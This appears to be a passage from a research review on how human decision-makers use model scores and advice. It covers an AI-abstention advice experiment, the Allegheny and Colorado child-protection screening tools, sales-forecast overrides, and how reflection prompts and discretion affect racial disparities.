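The time a prompt takes has little to do with how much it helps. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, people who saw the disclaimer spent about as long on the advice as people who saw plain advice, while working out an implied answer took nearly twice as long with the jars, yet the disclaimer had better results. A fixed delay is easier to plan for. Thirty seconds for each of the hotline's 80 or more daily decisions would take at least 40 minutes of staff time a day. That is reasonable if it prevents even a few bad decisions, but hard to justify if it only makes people accept less advice, good and bad alike.

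People may also stop noticing a prompt they see all the time. Bo and colleagues expect this to happen with a fixed disclaimer, and suggest varying it or showing it only where errors are common. Each person in their experiment saw the disclaimer at most four times, and the meal experiment lasted about 15 minutes, so neither can show whether office workers would still notice the same prompt after a year.

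Some evidence suggests that people tire of advice itself. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight personal finance decisions. The AI advised one group on all eight and the other on all but two of the middle four. The instructions told the second group that the AI advised only when it judged its input to be beneficial, but the researchers had chosen the skipped decisions at random. They compared how often people switched to the AI's recommendation in the last two decisions, when both groups got advice.

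Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, 38.2 percent switched if the AI had always given advice and 53.3 percent if it had sometimes given none. Among everyone else, the rates were 73.4 and 68.1 percent respectively, which is not a significant difference.

The self-rated experts seem to have lost patience with constant advice. When their own first answer was wrong, they took the AI's advice 56.7 percent of the time early on and 41.4 percent later, though the fall was only marginally significant. It occurred within eight decisions, even though the advice was never wrong. When the advice came with gaps, the rate rose from 60.6 to 67.2 percent.

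Because all the advice was sound, the experiment cannot show whether people became more selective. The gaps raised experts' acceptance most clearly where their first answer was wrong and the advice would improve it (*p* = 0.055). Experts' final answers were also more often correct, but accepting more good advice would have that effect whether or not they could have recognized bad advice. Testing selectivity would require some wrong recommendations among the last decisions.

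The comparison may also make constant advice look worse than it is. In place of the two gaps, the control group was advised to switch to a different good option, even if they had already chosen one that was just as good. Experts may have tired of pointless corrections rather than of advice itself. Wolczynski and colleagues found no link between how many disagreements an expert encountered and her later acceptance of advice. This counts against the explanation, but the group was too small to rule it out.

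They attribute the effect to mental burden, which experts rated at 2.14 out of 5 with gaps and 2.64 without. But they estimate that the lower burden raised experts' acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, out of a 15-point difference.

If constant advice tires experts, constant prompts may too, and experts are the people most likely to have private information. This is a reason to show a reflection prompt selectively, for example only when the score is high enough to trigger a default or when the screener is about to override it. But people may take an occasional prompt to mean that the system has found something wrong with that case, much as participants in this experiment were told that there was a reason when the AI gave no advice. A field trial lasting several months could vary how often the prompt appears and record whether people's treatment of good and bad advice changes as the prompt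 becomes familiar.

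## What field studies show about workers who know more than the model

Field studies can show how people use information the model lacks when the decisions are real and the information is messy, such as a caller's story. But researchers usually can't control who knows what. Much of the evidence comes from the child protection hotline in Allegheny County.

### What call screeners believed about the score

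In 2021, five years after the county introduced the tool, Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37.5 hours at the hotline observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. The county had told staff little about the model because the model's designers and county administrators worried that people who knew the inputs would enter data to get the score they wanted. So the staff worked out how the model behaved for themselves, sometimes by betting on a score before it appeared.

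The screeners were right that earlier referrals and younger victims raise the score. They also thought that adding people to a report raises it, but this is true only of parents and alleged perpetrators, and adding children lowers it. One screener told the researchers that the allegation had no effect on the score, then re-ran an old truancy case with new allegations of neglect and drug use and saw the score go up. Anyone who believes the score ignores the allegation is likely to double count it.

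Staff also knew things that changed the meaning of the model's inputs. Some families had many referrals because separated parents kept reporting each other. The number of referrals is shared information, but the reason for them is private and means the score should be lower. A screener can make that correction only if she knows the model counts referrals, so a list of inputs would help her even though the model already has the referral records.

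Some staff said they went along with high scores against their own judgment because an analytics team discussed overrides at monthly meetings. A reflection prompt can do little for workers who already trust their own information but feel unable to act on it. One screener, who said she had never changed a recommendation because of the score, changed one to "investigate" while the researchers watched. The study covered 13 people from one office, so it can show that these problems exist but not how common they are.

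### Decisions made with faulty scores

For more than a year after the launch in 2016, the tool often displayed the wrong score because its database queries returned zeros for facts that were in the records. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* compares the displayed scores with recalculated ones, using 11,802 referrals on which staff had discretion, from before and after the launch. Most of the errors were small.

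The staff investigated about 45 percent of referrals both before and after the launch, but their choices followed the score more closely afterwards. They still caught some of its errors. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and around 30 percent of the rest. When a message on the screen said that an investigation was mandatory unless a supervisor agreed otherwise, they investigated 66 percent of cases overall and 57 percent of those where the message was a mistake. They were worse at spotting scores that were too high than scores that were too low, except at the top of the scale.

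This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about private information. The correct facts were in records that the model should have used and that staff could open. A screener who noticed that a family with a suspiciously low score had three earlier referrals was catching an error in shared information. A screener who read the records but never looked at the score would also have investigated more of the families with worse records.

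Part of the pattern may arise because investigations changed the recalculated scores. The researchers recalculated the scores from later records, and the recorded roles of adults in a case can change as it develops. If an investigation led the office to name a different perpetrator, the family's recalculated score could rise as a result. The researchers expect such changes to matter less than the false zeros, but one of their results is hard to explain without them. Families that should have had the mandatory message were about equally likely to face an investigation whatever score appeared, even one more than 12 points too low. Yet the investigation rate for such families had risen from 58 to 71 percent when the tool was introduced. It is unclear why introducing the tool would raise the rate if the displayed score made no difference. Repeating the analysis with only the false zeros would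 help to settle how much the changes in recorded roles matter.

### Racial gaps in investigations

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the staff's decisions from August 2016 to May 2018 with a policy that the county never used, in which every score of 15 or more leads to an investigation and every lower score does not. The county later sent corrected data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, re-ran the analysis and found that the main results held. GroupLens (2022), a research lab at the University of Minnesota, gives the corrected shares of children investigated in a post with the same title as the original paper:

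| | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone (hypothetical) | 68% | 50% | 18 points |
| Staff with the score | 50% | 43% | 7 points |

In interviews, staff said they discounted records with no bearing on the current report, such as a prison sentence from ten years ago. Black families in the county tend to have more of these records, so discounting the records would narrow the racial gap. Most of the staff said they had not been trying to narrow it.

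A narrower gap does not show that the workers chose well. If they had followed the score in 40 percent of cases and decided the rest by a lottery with the same odds for everyone, the gap would also have shrunk to about 7 points (0.4 × 18).

The available measure of accuracy can't distinguish good judgment from chance. In the original data, the score alone was 51.0 percent accurate and the staff 46.5 percent. The researchers counted an investigation as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or was the subject of another report within two months. They counted closing the case as correct if neither happened. If most children have neither outcome, an office that investigated nobody would beat both the score and the staff. The staff also said that they were judging whether a child was safe now, which the model doesn't predict.

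It is also unclear how the tool affected the gap. In the original data, the gap was 11.3 points before the launch and 9 points afterwards. But the whole hotline started using the tool at once, so other changes in policy or in the calls could explain the difference.

### When the decision hides the outcome

Cheng and colleagues point out another weakness in their accuracy figures. Deciding to investigate changes what happens next, so nobody sees how the other decision would have turned out. Most records of overrides have the same weakness.

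Suppose 100 families have the same high score, and an investigation would lead to a child's removal in 30 of them. A screener closes 50 of the cases by coin toss and investigates the rest. About 15 children from the investigated families go into foster care, compared with perhaps two from the other families, after someone calls again. In the records, she appears very good at picking out the safe families, even though she chose at random.

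The same gap limits what the model can learn. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) reports that the Allegheny hotline receives about 15,000 calls a year, not all of which can be investigated, and that the model estimates the chance that an investigation will end in a placement. If screeners have always closed a certain kind of report without an investigation, the model has few examples of that kind to learn from. A screener who overrides the score on such a report may be right, but there are no data to confirm it.

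Researchers can get around this problem if they find an outcome that someone records for every child, whatever the hotline decides.

### A randomized trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, used hospital records for this purpose. From November 2020 to March 2022, they ran a randomized trial in a large Colorado county with a tool much like Allegheny's. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. They assigned 4,681 children, by household, to have their scores either shown to the teams or hidden from them. About 170 workers took part.

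These workers knew that the model relied mostly on the family's past involvement with child protection services and had no access to the current allegation. Training before the trial gave examples of when the allegation should outweigh the score. State law requires an investigation if there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history and a low score. A long history and a high score do not justify one if the new allegation would not count as abuse or neglect. The teams also heard the whole allegation read aloud before anyone opened the score. So the county combined feature transparency with guidance on when to depart from the model, and had people consider their private information before they saw its output.

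The teams investigated the same share of children with and without scores, but those in the group with scores had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower (*p* = 0.046). That *p*-value implies a 95 percent interval from almost no effect to a reduction of about 0.10 standard deviations. The researchers had chosen the six components in advance, but not the index that combines them.

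The improvement came from investigating more of the children who were coming to harm and fewer of those in better health, not from investigating more of the high-scoring children. In their discussion notes, the teams put more emphasis on family structure and on recent changes in the family's circumstances. Workers could already look up nearly everything the model used, so the score gave them few new facts. Grimon and Mills suggest that it saved them the effort of piecing together a family's history and left them more attention for the current allegation. They also estimate that teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone, though this estimate rests on statistical modeling because no cases were decided by the score alone.

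This is the best field evidence here that people can usefully combine private information with a model's output. But the trial varied whether workers could see the score, and it had no group that saw the score without knowing its inputs, so it can't show how much that knowledge contributed. Comparing Colorado with Allegheny can't show this either, because the Colorado workers decided in teams and had no default to investigate high scores.

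### Overrides in business records

Companies that forecast sales have an easier time evaluating overrides. They usually see what sold whether or not anyone changed the forecast, so researchers can compare the model's error with the error after the change. (If the shelf ran empty, they know only that demand was at least as high as sales.)

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) made this comparison in *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, using more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. In three of the four, planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often reduced accuracy. This is roughly what we would expect if planners make large changes when they know something definite, such as the loss of a big customer, and small ones when they feel they ought to do something. Upward adjustments were also less likely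 to help than downward ones. Similarly, Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl (2022) found that at a retailer that used AI forecasts, large upward adjustments were frequent and often inaccurate, while large downward ones were rarer and generally more accurate.

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied merchants at a car parts retailer who could override a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profit on average but raised it for products in the growth stage. A new part has little sales history, so a merchant who knows which cars are reaching the age when they need it may have a lot to add. For an old part, the sales history probably contains most of what she knows. The retailer could allow overrides only for products in the growth stage, without using any prompt. A prompt would be worth adding if merchants also knew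 something important about a few of the older products.

Another possible explanation for the growth-stage result is that the merchants saw sales rising and extended the trend further than the tool did. In that case, they made better use of information the tool also had, and a message about missing inputs would not help them do that.

Records of overrides are rarely enough to answer this kind of question, because they contain the number someone entered but not the fact behind it. In the radiology experiment, researchers could give or withhold the patient's history, but a researcher using a retailer's database can't control what a planner hears on the phone.

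Without the reason, a good override also looks the same as a lucky one. Suppose a model's forecasts typically miss by 30 units, up or down, and the errors follow a bell curve. If a planner who knows nothing moves every forecast by 5 units in a direction chosen by coin toss, she will improve about 47 percent of them. If she moves them by 20 units, she will still improve about 37 percent. A manager who reviews the planner's successes will find hundreds of examples, and the planner may sincerely remember having had a feeling about each one. The test for human expertise described earlier can show that a set of judgments contains real knowledge, but not which judgments contain it.

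A reflection prompt that asked workers, before the outcome was known, why they were overriding the model would produce useful data even if it did not improve the decision. After a few hundred overrides, a company could check whether those explained by "customer told me about a promotion" led to better forecasts than those explained by "seems low".

### Impressions that carry bias

When people are prompted to use what the model lacks, some will use prejudice. A feeling that a family is "the type" is also missing from any database, and it can seem like insight to the person who has it.

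In the Colorado trial, teams that could not see the scores investigated Black children with low scores at much higher rates than other children with low scores. When teams could see the scores, the rates were similar, and the researchers found no clear rise in harm accompanying the drop in investigations. Something other than recorded risk had apparently driven the extra investigations, and a prompt that directed attention away from the score might have sustained them. However, only 3.6 percent of the children in the trial were Black, or about 170, so the trial could have missed a real difference in their need for help.

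*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In Allegheny County, overrides instead narrowed the racial gap. Discretion can evidently widen or narrow racial gaps, and its effect in one office is a poor guide to its effect in another.

The private facts may also be biased before they reach the screener. Some of the Allegheny staff thought that people reported Black families too readily and white families too seldom. One screener, who had a case of a white teenager needing nine root canals, believed the dentist had not reported it because the boy was white. Even a screener who carefully considers everything a caller said relies on what that caller chose to report. Another screener admitted that a dirty house could prompt "a value or moral judgment" and found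 the score a useful check in such cases, so a reminder of what the model doesn't know would be the wrong prompt for that screener.

The wording of the prompt could reduce the risk of bias. A screener can answer "Does anything about this family concern you?" with only an impression, but "What did the caller see or hear that the records do not show?" calls for a fact with a source. This narrower question leaves out anything a screener can't put into words, but a supervisor can check a stated fact, and an agency can check whether staff give different reasons for similar families of different races. None of these field studies compared decisions with and without a prompt, so they cannot show whether either wording would increase or reduce bias.

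### What happened to the tools, and the nearest thing to a deployed prompt

Some agencies have dropped these tools and others have kept them. Los Angeles County and Illinois dropped commercial risk models after brief trials, and Los Angeles then began work with the team that built Allegheny's tool. In a 2022 review, the Associated Press raised concerns about the reliability of such tools and their effect on racial disparities, and reported that related issues had already led some agencies to abandon plans to use them. Oregon stopped using its tool that year. Allegheny County was still using its tool in 2024, and the Colorado county made scores available for all children when the trial ended.

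None of the deployed systems described here has been used to compare a screen that has a reflection prompt with one that doesn't. Allegheny County came closest to using such a prompt. Staff there must explain in a text box why they are overriding a mandatory investigation, a step the tool's designers added partly to slow people down and make them reflect. Kawakami and colleagues found that staff considered it tedious. Some doubted that anyone used what they wrote, and others had received replies that only explained why the score was right.

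The box also appears only when a screener overrides the score, so she doesn't have to justify following a high score against strong evidence from the caller. Some staff said that avoiding the extra work was a reason to go along with the score. The box may prompt some reflection, but it also makes overriding more work, so in practice it may have much the same effect as a message to trust the score more.
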